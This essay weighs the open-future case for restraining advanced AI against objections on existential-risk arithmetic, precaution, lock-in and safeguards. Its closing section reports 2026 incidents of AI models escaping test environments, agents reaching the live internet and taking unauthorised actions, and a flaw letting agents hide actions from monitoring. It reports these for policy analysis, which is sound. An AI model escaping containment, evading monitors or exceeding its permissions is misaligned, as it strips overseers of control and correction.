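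Thiel also has a political reason to fear a slowdown. He told the Hoover Institution that without growth, people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and society would become more autocratic. That could well happen if growth stopped everywhere. But a limit on the most advanced AI would leave people free to build houses, develop medicines and improve the AI they already have. It would cause the stagnation Thiel fears only if little else could make people richer, and he does think not much is happening outside AI.

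## Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much if its reasoning, applied consistently, also supports plainly unacceptable conclusions. In the eleventh century, for example, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, the greatest conceivable being, must exist, because a being that did not exist would not be the greatest conceivable. In a famous reply, the monk Gaunilo said that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a greatest conceivable island. His reply suggests that Anselm's argument is flawed, but it does not identify the faulty step, and a defender can still look for a relevant difference between God and an island.

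A similar objection could be made to the argument that people who want an open future should accept some restraint on AI because certain losses would be permanent. The same reasoning might justify regulating spelling checkers, delaying new technology for ten million years, racing to build the very systems that worry people, or abolishing constitutions. Each of these conclusions depends on a different part of the reasoning, so answering one may not answer the others.

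### A rule for every fear

Suppose someone claims spelling checkers have a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off an AI takeover. Nobody can disprove this. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, removing that chance saves one year on average. A rule that blocks 1% of all experiments for 50 years loses only half a year's worth of experiments. The rule is therefore worth adopting under the break-even calculation for temporary rules, and so is almost any rule that somebody can connect to the end of the world.

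This result depends mostly on the figure of a billion years, and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives reasons to think that such figures are usually far too high. For example, people who calculate the value of removing a single danger often ignore all the others. If the world faces a constant 0.1% risk each year from other sources, the future lasts 1,000 years on average. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing that future then saves about half a minute, and the rule on spelling checkers loses 500,000 times more than it saves.

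The correction also matters for serious proposals. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On the most favourable of three models, the original cost was between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. With a background risk of 20% per century, it rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, rather than in every future one, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. That is more than the roughly $100 per year of life saved that he estimates for the best global health charities.

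He also thinks that people confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods. Bostrom once calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, because the Earth could support 10^16 people over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. The seemingly negligible cut would therefore require reducing the risk per century roughly 100,000-fold and keeping it there for a billion years.

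Later generations would have to do most of this, and Thorstad asks whether there are ethical limits on how we may bind people who had no say in the agreement. The question should trouble a dynamist, because if protection is astronomically valuable only when every later generation obeys the same safety rules, securing that value might require something close to value lock-in.

His last correction is that, on standard projections of falling birth rates, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would leave far fewer people to try things than the number of years suggests. However, the projections could easily be wrong over such a long period, and they exclude digital minds.

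These corrections shrink the problem but don't remove it. If there is a 1% chance that the risk soon falls to almost nothing and humanity lasts a billion years, the future lasts at least ten million years on average. A critic can then justify the rule on spelling checkers again by replacing "one in a billion" with "one in ten million". *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to his paper, cites an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives. A one-in-10^36 chance that this estimate is right gives the same expected number of lives as Bostrom's 10^16 for certain.

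### Can we ignore tiny probabilities?

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the obvious remedy, ignoring chances below some threshold, is harder than it sounds. In its example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

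Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and sometimes gives up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous.
- It is timid, and sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

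The rule on spelling checkers comes from recklessness, which many philosophers call fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses that name for the view that we should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of extreme disaster by a tiny amount. Recklessness also causes trouble with infinity, because under modest further assumptions a reckless person must prefer any chance of an endless future to any finite benefit, even a certain one.

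But a timid theory can also have the odd result that the value of saving our future depends on how things went in distant galaxies we can never affect. If enough good things have already happened elsewhere, our survival might add almost nothing.

A plain threshold also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million. A 1% chance of AI takeover over eighty years, spread evenly, is about one in three million on any given day. If we treat a takeover on each day as a separate outcome, we ignore the whole 1%. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by asking how likely an outcome at least as bad as a takeover is, which counts all the days together. Their version still goes wrong near the threshold. Applied to losses, it would treat a chance of human extinction just below the threshold as no worse than a chance of one death just above it.

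They conclude that every option has serious drawbacks, and they do not recommend one. In practice, a person who fears spelling checkers also cannot know whether the rule would raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. The office that inspects spelling checkers might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of growing into a permanent tyranny, or of delaying the software that would have prevented a takeover. Without evidence that one of these chances is larger than the others, she has no reason to expect the rule to help.

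This gives a dynamist a good reason to disregard such fears without naming a threshold. It does not let her disregard AI takeover in general, since the survey medians, from 0.38% to 10%, are far above one in a billion. But a policy's value depends on how much it changes the risk. A form that companies must fill in before training a model might remove a ten-thousandth of a 1% risk, which is one in a million. People who defend the form with an astronomical number are making the same argument as the person who fears spelling checkers, unless they have evidence that the form works.

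### Ten million years of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling our galactic supercluster loses at least ten trillion potential lives. He argued that preventing extinction still matters far more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay would lose only a minute fraction of all possible future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts all those lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

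Bostrom's point was that safety should take priority over speed, and he thought we could realistically affect the timing by years or decades. He was not proposing a ten-million-year pause. Still, his argument implies that such a pause would be worth a one-percentage-point cut in risk, and a critic could use that conclusion against it, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years.

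The exchange rate assumes that waiting is safe. Toby Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at one in 10,000 per century, which would leave humanity about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million years. If the delayed technology would have protected us from those disasters, a delay of about 10,000 years would cancel the one-point gain. Human-made dangers would cancel it much sooner. The tournament experts' forecasts implied a roughly 3% risk by 2100 from causes other than AI. If advanced AI would have removed that risk, a delay of about 27 years would cancel the gain.

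The argument depends even more on whose lives count. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which we have obligations to people who exist or will exist but no reason to create extra happy people. If extinction would shorten the life of each living person by an average of 40 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save each of them 0.4 years on average, or about five months. That is valuable, but an ordinary health programme might do comparable good.

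The balance shifts again if the new technology could extend life enormously. About 0.75% of the world's people now die each year, and on this view those who died during a delay would lose nearly everything they stood to gain. Reducing the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point would then justify waiting only about sixteen months.

| What counts, and what happens during the delay | Delay that a one-point cut in risk would justify |
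|---|---|
| All possible future lives; waiting is safe | More than 10 million years |
| All possible future lives; natural disasters continue | About 10,000 years |
| All possible future lives; other dangers continue at the tournament experts' rate | About 27 years |
| Only people alive now; new technology would vastly extend their lives | About 16 months |

The charge therefore succeeds against someone who wants to maximise the number of future lives and treats delay as harmless. A dynamist need not hold that view, because she wants people to be able to find and correct their mistakes, and people who die during a delay lose that ability too. But she can't use Bostrom's enormous numbers of future lives to argue for restraint and then switch to the interests of living people when the delay gets long. If she counts mainly the living, she can justify a pause of a few years only if it cuts the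 risk substantially.

### Precaution against precaution

The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, as the philosopher Neil Manson showed in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He found that versions of the precautionary principle have three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about whether an activity might cause it, and a remedy. In the version he criticised most sharply, the damage is a catastrophe and the standard is bare possibility, so we should apply the remedy to any activity that could possibly lead to catastrophe. But the remedy could possibly lead to catastrophe as well, so the principle also forbids the remedy.

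Manson compared this to a well-known problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss. The problem is that another possible god might punish people for believing in the first one, and the wager gives no way to choose between the two.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all carry some risk. A strict test for new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but leaves others without good ones. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. This fits the dispute over AI fairly well. People who have thought for years about misaligned machines easily see the danger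 of letting a company continue, while those who have spent that time thinking about governments see the danger of giving a government the power to stop it.

A head of state could therefore use the argument to justify a race to advanced AI, saying that a rival country might lock in its own rule if it got there first. A libertarian could use it to oppose any AI regulator, on the grounds that the agency might one day become a tyranny that nobody can remove. Both arguments have the same form as the argument for restraint, with a different final outcome in place of AI takeover.

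So symmetry defeats any version of the argument that considers possible catastrophes on only one side. Sunstein's narrower answer was to take special precautions against truly catastrophic risks when we cannot assign probabilities to them, but he wanted regulators to consider the costs of those precautions and the new risks they create.

Counting both sides also makes the astronomical size of the future matter much less to the argument. If a rule could either save a billion-year future or destroy it, the billion years appear on both sides and cancel out, leaving only the probability of each outcome to compare. An advocate of restraint can no longer say that the stakes are so high that the odds hardly matter, because when both outcomes are final, the choice depends mainly on the odds.

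Racing looks worse overall on this accounting, but each country can still have a reason to race. Suppose country A estimates a 10% chance that country B will pull ahead and lock in its rule. If A alone speeds up, that chance falls to 7% but the risk of AI takeover rises by 2 points, so A's total risk falls by one point. B reasons the same way. If both speed up, neither gains on the other, so each still faces a 10% chance of the other's lock-in, and the takeover risk has risen by 4 points. Each government weighed both dangers correctly for its own decision, but together they made the world more dangerous. The argument for restraint therefore supports an agreement to slow down more clearly than it supports either country slowing down alone.

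### When a policy adds one danger and removes another

Suppose a government could put all advanced AI development under one closely guarded national project. Fewer careless companies would have access to dangerous systems, which would lower the risk of AI takeover by 2 percentage points. But a few officials would control all of those systems, which would raise the risk of permanent tyranny by 1 point. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the policy lowers the total risk of permanently losing an open future by 1 point, and someone who values that future has a reason to support it. If the policy would instead raise the risk of tyranny by 3 points, the total risk would rise by 1 point, and the same person would have the same reason to oppose it.

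The endings may not be equally bad. Let *w* be how bad permanent tyranny is compared with AI takeover, so that *w* = 2 means tyranny is twice as bad. The policy is worthwhile if *w* times the increase in the risk of tyranny is less than 2 percentage points. The table gives the net result in percentage points of takeover risk.

| How bad tyranny is compared with takeover (*w*) | Risk of tyranny rises by 1 point | Risk of tyranny rises by 3 points |
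|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | Gain of 1.5 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Equally bad | Gain of 1 | Loss of 1 |
| Twice as bad | No difference | Loss of 4 |
| Three times as bad | Loss of 1 | Loss of 7 |

People could reasonably disagree about *w*. If takeover means everyone dies, while a tyranny that looks permanent still has a 50% chance of collapsing with humanity's prospects intact, tyranny might be about half as bad as takeover. Someone who thinks a tyrant with perfect surveillance could make billions of people miserable for millions of years might put *w* well above 1. AI takeover could also leave people alive and comfortable but powerless, which would raise *w* too. People who disagree about the policy can use the numbers to identify what they disagree about, though not to settle it.

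If the two outcomes are weighted equally, the conclusion reverses once the policy adds more than 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The published estimates of the risk of world totalitarianism are rough, and nobody has a method for measuring how much one policy would change it. If the policy's effects on the two risks are close in size, we don't know whether it would do more good than harm.

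This favours policies that cut one risk much more than they raise the other. A national project that cuts takeover risk by 2 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 1 point lowers the total risk by 1 point. A requirement for outside inspections that cuts takeover risk by 1.2 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 0.1 lowers the total by 1.1 points, though someone who counted only takeover risk would choose the project. If the tyranny estimates were ten times too low, inspections would still lower the total risk by 0.2 points, while the project would raise it by 8.

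### Constitutions, schools and stars

The remaining objection is that almost everything important closes some options. A constitution limits what later majorities can do, schools shape children before they are old enough to object, and the first people to settle another planet will decide much for those who come after them. If we should avoid narrowing the future, it seems we should avoid all of these.

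The objection that the argument proves too much works against the slogan "keep every option open", but dynamism allows binding promises. The argument for restraint starts from the value of finding and correcting mistakes, so it counts only against acts that prevent correction, and most acts that close options don't. The test is whether people who might regret a decision will still exist, be able to notice what is wrong, and have the power to change it.

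Most constitutions pass the test. Germany's is one of the strictest, because Article 79 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But it largely protects the means by which Germans can correct everything else, and Article 146 still allows them to adopt a new constitution. A constitution that had no procedure for replacing it and was enforced by loyal AI systems would fail the test, even if its contents were excellent.

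Schooling is a closer case. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults must preserve certain choices for children until they can make them for themselves. He discussed Amish parents in Wisconsin, who in 1972 won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents wanted to protect their way of life, while the state wanted the children to be able to choose another. Every upbringing closes off some options, but ordinary schools are bad at fixing people's values for good. The argument implies that we should forbid a technology that guaranteed what children will believe as adults, which hardly seems absurd.

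The charge is strongest for space settlement. The first people to reach a star system might keep it for good, so the argument gives a reason to delay the first claims. Some dynamists will dislike that, since a new frontier is about the best place for experiments. But the restraint need not be extreme, because a rule could limit who may own a star without banning visits to it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, and people have launched thousands of spacecraft since then.

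### How good does the evidence have to be?

Another way to stop the argument from licensing every rule is to require good evidence of danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the present estimates would fail any such requirement. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways:

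- An insurer uses past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animal species is not similar enough to help.
- An astronomer can calculate the danger from asteroids, because physics relates the size of an asteroid to how often one that size hits the Earth. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.
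- What remains is judgement, and the judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate of the AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate of the superforecasters.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second will overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

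Their objection is political as well as statistical. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They also warn that multiplying an unreliable probability by an enormous loss repeats the reasoning of Pascal's wager.

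One reader replied that if we can't estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is small, but thought they should also do some good if it is large. That seems right, since a parliament that does nothing because the forecasts are poor has still made a decision, which will turn out to be a bad one if the danger was real.

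Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in part by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle will appeal to a dynamist, but it only assigns the burden of proof and doesn't help us estimate the risk. One could also say that a company has to justify exposing everyone else to a danger they did not agree to. The same standard applies to predictions of permanent tyranny, which have no precedent either, so somebody who dismisses the risk of AI takeover as speculation can't then oppose an AI agency on the grounds that it might enslave the world.

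The evidence has also changed since 2024. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave people something to investigate besides forecasts, but it still doesn't yield a probability. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a projection from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe present systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

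Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests describing the evidence in a way that shows how much we don't know. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are definitely blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the "Plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. If someone insists on a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars, but that number doesn't show that you know nothing about the other three sides.

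An expert who gives AI extinction a 25% probability might have strong evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. Or she might have almost no evidence, with a weight of 0.1% for catastrophe (the Belief) and 0.3% against it, which leaves a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one.

His method doesn't cover what to do with the answers, but a dynamist could use them to require more evidence for rules that impose a greater burden. High Plausibility might be enough to justify research, or a duty to report accidents. A rule that stopped many people from experimenting would need substantial Belief, both that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it. A single threshold would work less well, because one high enough to keep out frivolous rules might also rule out precautions that impose little burden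 against a danger that becomes clear only once it is too late.

### Rules that expire and fears that don't

Requiring restraint to be reversible avoids some of the argument's worst conclusions. A pause that lapses after two years unless legislators renew it can't become a ten-million-year delay unless a great many people agree to it along the way. The requirement also weakens the symmetry between regulating and racing. Voters can abolish an AI agency that does more harm than good, as long as it hasn't acquired its own automated police, but nobody can recall a system that has taken control of the world. A country that wins a race by handing its weapons to a system that could take control has therefore taken the less reversible risk.

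Making rules reversible doesn't stop people from passing them over frivolous fears. Suppose that every rule expires after 50 years and blocks only 1% of the experiments that the other rules still allow. Each rule would seem minor, but a hundred of them would leave about 37% of experiments, and five hundred would leave less than 1%. If people keep finding new things to fear, new rules will replace the old ones as they expire, and the future could close even though no rule is permanent. So a dynamist has to consider the total burden, and can't approve each rule just because it will expire.

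Some dangers may also need permanent restraint. If there is a cheap way to destroy civilisation, a law against using it shouldn't lapse after five years. Requiring every restraint to be temporary would then rule out protection that an open future needs. Only the law's aim would have to be permanent, so legislators could still review how it is enforced and replace harsh methods as gentler ones are found.

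An argument with all these limits can support a pause, an inspection regime or a licence for the most powerful systems if there is evidence that the measure lowers the combined risk of takeover and tyranny by enough to justify what it blocks. It can't support a measure simply because the future is very long. It is therefore much weaker than the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, and its advocates must justify each new policy separately.

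## Which safeguards keep trial and error going?

Keeping the future open may require deliberately making some protections permanent. William MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his claim that unless we lock in certain institutions and ideas, values could become fixed far more completely. He argued that if we left everything to competition, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others.

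Some of what he wanted to protect is modest, such as free speech, which allows the criticism that trial and error needs. But he also suggested international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. A dynamist would find that much harder to accept, because somebody would have to limit how many children people have or where they may live. The paradox is a reason to lock in some safeguards, but it doesn't provide a way to choose them.

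### Fixing the procedure and leaving the result open

Karl Popper described a similar problem in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In his "paradox of tolerance", a society that tolerates everyone, including people who would end tolerance by force, will lose its tolerance. He did not want to silence intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, once their followers refused to argue and turned to violence.

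Popper's limit depends mostly on what people do, so voters and courts can judge each case as it comes and change their minds later. MacAskill's paradox is harder because protection might have to exist before anyone attacks. A tolerant country can arrest an armed gang that starts beating up opponents, but if the gang had a large enough lead in AI, nobody could arrest it. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, and censors have long claimed that their opponents would be worse.

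*AGI and Lock-in* has a more precise proposal, in which people build an institution that can change only through processes they endorse, such as voting or reflection. Loyal AI systems would defend it against coups, invasion and gradual drift, but would carry out whatever the voters decided. Germany's constitution is designed to do something similar, with human judges instead of AI systems.

The founders might endorse too few sources of change, though. In 1860, amending the US Constitution to abolish slavery required the approval of three-quarters of the 33 states, and only 18 were free states. Slavery ended after a civil war, which was outside any accepted procedure. Machines that protected the amendment rule perfectly might have protected slavery too. So a dynamist should want the rules to be fairly easy to change, even if that makes the institution less stable.

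### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life would be. People would put off irreversible steps, such as locking in values or settling other stars, until they had worked out what they wanted. In 2022, MacAskill thought it could be worth spending many centuries on this.

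MacAskill's proposal for a long reflection fits the dynamist's wish to correct mistakes before they become permanent. But people also change their values by trying things. Many patients probably stopped objecting to women doctors after being treated by one, rather than after hearing a good argument. A long reflection that consisted mainly of debate would leave out much of how people learn. MacAskill could accept this, since he also wants political experiments.

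Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. A viatopia is an intermediate stage in which society is heading for a "near-best future", even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. The paper compares it to the higher ground that adventurers lost in the wilderness should climb to see the terrain, even if they don't know where they are going.

He provisionally lists what such a society needs, including wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. The society would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that favor better arguments.

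MacAskill contrasts this with designing a utopia, which he thinks people have always done badly, and with Popper's piecemeal reform, which he thinks is insufficient. He argues that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that solving the most urgent ones separately would not tell us whether to speed up AI to get cures sooner or slow it down for safety. Popper might reply that we can decide which problems to tackle first without a picture of an ideal society, just as a hospital can decide which patients to treat first without a picture of perfect health.

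A dynamist might also dislike the phrase "near-best future", since it suggests a destination, but most of the list concerns the ability to steer, which she wants too. Stability is the difficult item, because MacAskill wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, and somebody would have to keep them that way.

### Could the guardian of reflection lock in its own values?

Robin Hanson's main objection to the long reflection is that any power strong enough to enforce it, or to limit competition between nations, could lock in values permanently. He complained that MacAskill had not considered this risk.

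A world council that kept the peace while humanity deliberated would have to decide which acts are irreversible, so it could forbid a religious group's settlement on Mars, or an unusual way of raising children, as premature. After a century, most people alive would have grown up under its rules, and they might well conclude that the council's values were the ones humanity had reached by reflecting.

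Hanson also doubted that expert deliberation has changed values much. He suspected that many people want to regulate competition because they fear their own values would lose. He accepted that competition might eventually make values converge too, but guessed that central control would do it much faster.

MacAskill comes closest to an answer in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He admits that plans to give one country or project the lead in AI carry a "strong risk" of producing a single extremely powerful entity. He thinks the most promising versions would divide power among companies within the leading country, balance it within a coalition of democracies, or put it under a fully global project.

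This reply is more a concession to Hanson's point than a refutation of it. Dividing power makes abuse harder, but the members of a coalition could agree to exclude everyone else, and a global project would have no outside rival. The reply works better for measures that need no guardian. For example, a law that expires after twenty years delays a decision without creating a council to supervise humanity's thinking.

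### One test for five safeguards

For any safeguard, a dynamist can ask what risk it lowers, who gains power from it, how it ends, and which experiments it leaves free. The table gives rough answers for five proposals.

| Safeguard | Risk it lowers | Who gains power | How it ends | Experiments left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and outside audit | Hidden dangers, secret loyalties | Auditors and whoever licenses them | Legislators repeal the duty | Nearly all |
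| Defensive acceleration | Attacks that better defences can stop | Whoever adopts the defences | Funding stops; there is nothing to repeal | All |
| Radical optionality | A late or clumsy government response | Government agencies | Legislators cut budgets and powers | Nearly all, until the government acts |
| Temporary commitments | Bad rules that become permanent | Whoever decides on renewal | On a fixed date, unless renewed | Depends on the rule |
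| Limits on concentrated power | Coups and permanent tyranny | Rival suppliers, courts, legislatures | Preferably never | Nearly all, except attempts to seize power |

Helen Toner thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits fit Postrel's rules well, because they give people information to act on and make companies' promises easier to believe. She also values AI models that anyone can download and test, but would want some precautions before a company released its most advanced model this way.

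Outside reviewers have already found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. One flaw could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

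Transparency is not enough by itself, because finding a danger lowers the risk only if somebody then acts, and the company may be the only one who can. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that AI companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that an unwilling company could easily game a compulsory risk report.

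Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers. He calls this **defensive acceleration**, or "d/acc". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described someone at a fork in the road with a bear behind him. Standing still is dangerous, but so is taking the wrong road. Buterin fears both that AI will kill everyone and that people will try to prevent this by creating a world government nobody can escape.

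OpenAI's security work is a small example of the approach. While testing its defences in autumn 2026, the company found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. The fix required no licence or new agency, and it makes everyone who updates safer.

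Defence works best if no attacker gets too far ahead, but Buterin explains how one might. Suppose one company's AI is twice as capable as another's. If both double every year, the ratio stays at two. But if each grows at a rate proportional to its own capability, because better AI does better research, the gap widens. If the leader starts at 200% a year and the other at 100%, the ratio reaches three after three months and six in less than five months. Buterin's worst case is a sudden discovery that lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements first. Defensive technology could also help the wrong people, since it would protect a bad regime from invasion too.

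In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI while avoiding heavy rules for now. Their proposals include reporting duties, government testing of models, better security against theft and much higher spending on expert staff. Most of these would hardly slow anyone down. For example, they say an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

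They also want rules that officials can easily update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required a new law. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

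The approach depends on a clear warning, and it also gives the state more power. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and they suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, which helps less if the person trying to keep power is an elected politician.

Their argument for nearly unlimited spending is weaker. They say that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over, given what is at stake. That reasoning would support almost any AI-related programme, including several that interfered with one another. They also consider only the money, although the engineers a government hires might otherwise have been building defences.

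**Temporary commitments.** In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution have a sunset clause of perhaps twenty years. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

If AI systems did ten years' worth of ordinary research every year, a law set to expire after twenty years would last through two centuries' worth of change. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of on a date.

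MacAskill's successful example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. Countries outside the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were not final. This is evidence that an expiry date can make an agreement easier to reach, but it may not apply to agreements to give up a weapon, because Intelsat's members were sharing a profitable service.

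Whether an expiry date works as a safeguard depends on the circumstances when it arrives. If a ban on claiming resources in space lapsed after twenty years, whoever had the best rockets at the time might seize those resources permanently. An institution set up to be temporary might also refuse to close. A world agency with its own automated police could announce that the emergency had not ended, and voters would have no way to remove it.

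**Limits on concentrated power.** Expiry dates work only if someone can enforce them against the people in charge. MacAskill proposes that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, put it under several branches of government, and design it to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. He also wants security inside AI companies to restrict even senior executives, and suggests that democratic allies of the United States could build more data centres and chip factories to gain bargaining power.

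These limits do much less to prevent AI takeover and could make it more likely. If each of five independent projects has a 1% chance of losing control of its systems, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. MacAskill admits that some of these steps could also contribute to an arms race.

Unlike the other measures, a limit on concentrated power has little reason to expire. A two-year ban on secretly training military AI to obey one person, for example, would make no sense. Such a limit also leaves people free to try almost anything except taking that freedom from others. So it is probably the best candidate for what we should make permanent under MacAskill's paradox, although legislators should still be able to change how they enforce it.

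### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler safeguard, pausing some of their own work. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then reward it for completing tasks well (reinforcement learning). Both companies interrupted reinforcement learning that summer, and Anthropic later postponed pretraining.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
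|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | AI agents in tests took unauthorised actions on the internet | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
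| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks; not yet over in early December |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety during the August pause. OpenAI supplied the figures for the pause's length. Anthropic's summer pause was an embarrassment as well as a precaution, because the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reports that unauthorized actions by Claude triggered Anthropic's pause.

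OpenAI's September pause began after the model exploited a configuration error. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its ability to monitor agents and shut them down. It gave a public account on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

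OpenAI had separately stopped the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. This followed safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's delay had a different purpose. In September, Dario Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. He promised to extend the delay if progress is not satisfactory by then (Sambad English, *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

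Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its internal use of another. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 are to follow. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems.

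Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The article attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

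### How much did Anthropic's delay achieve?

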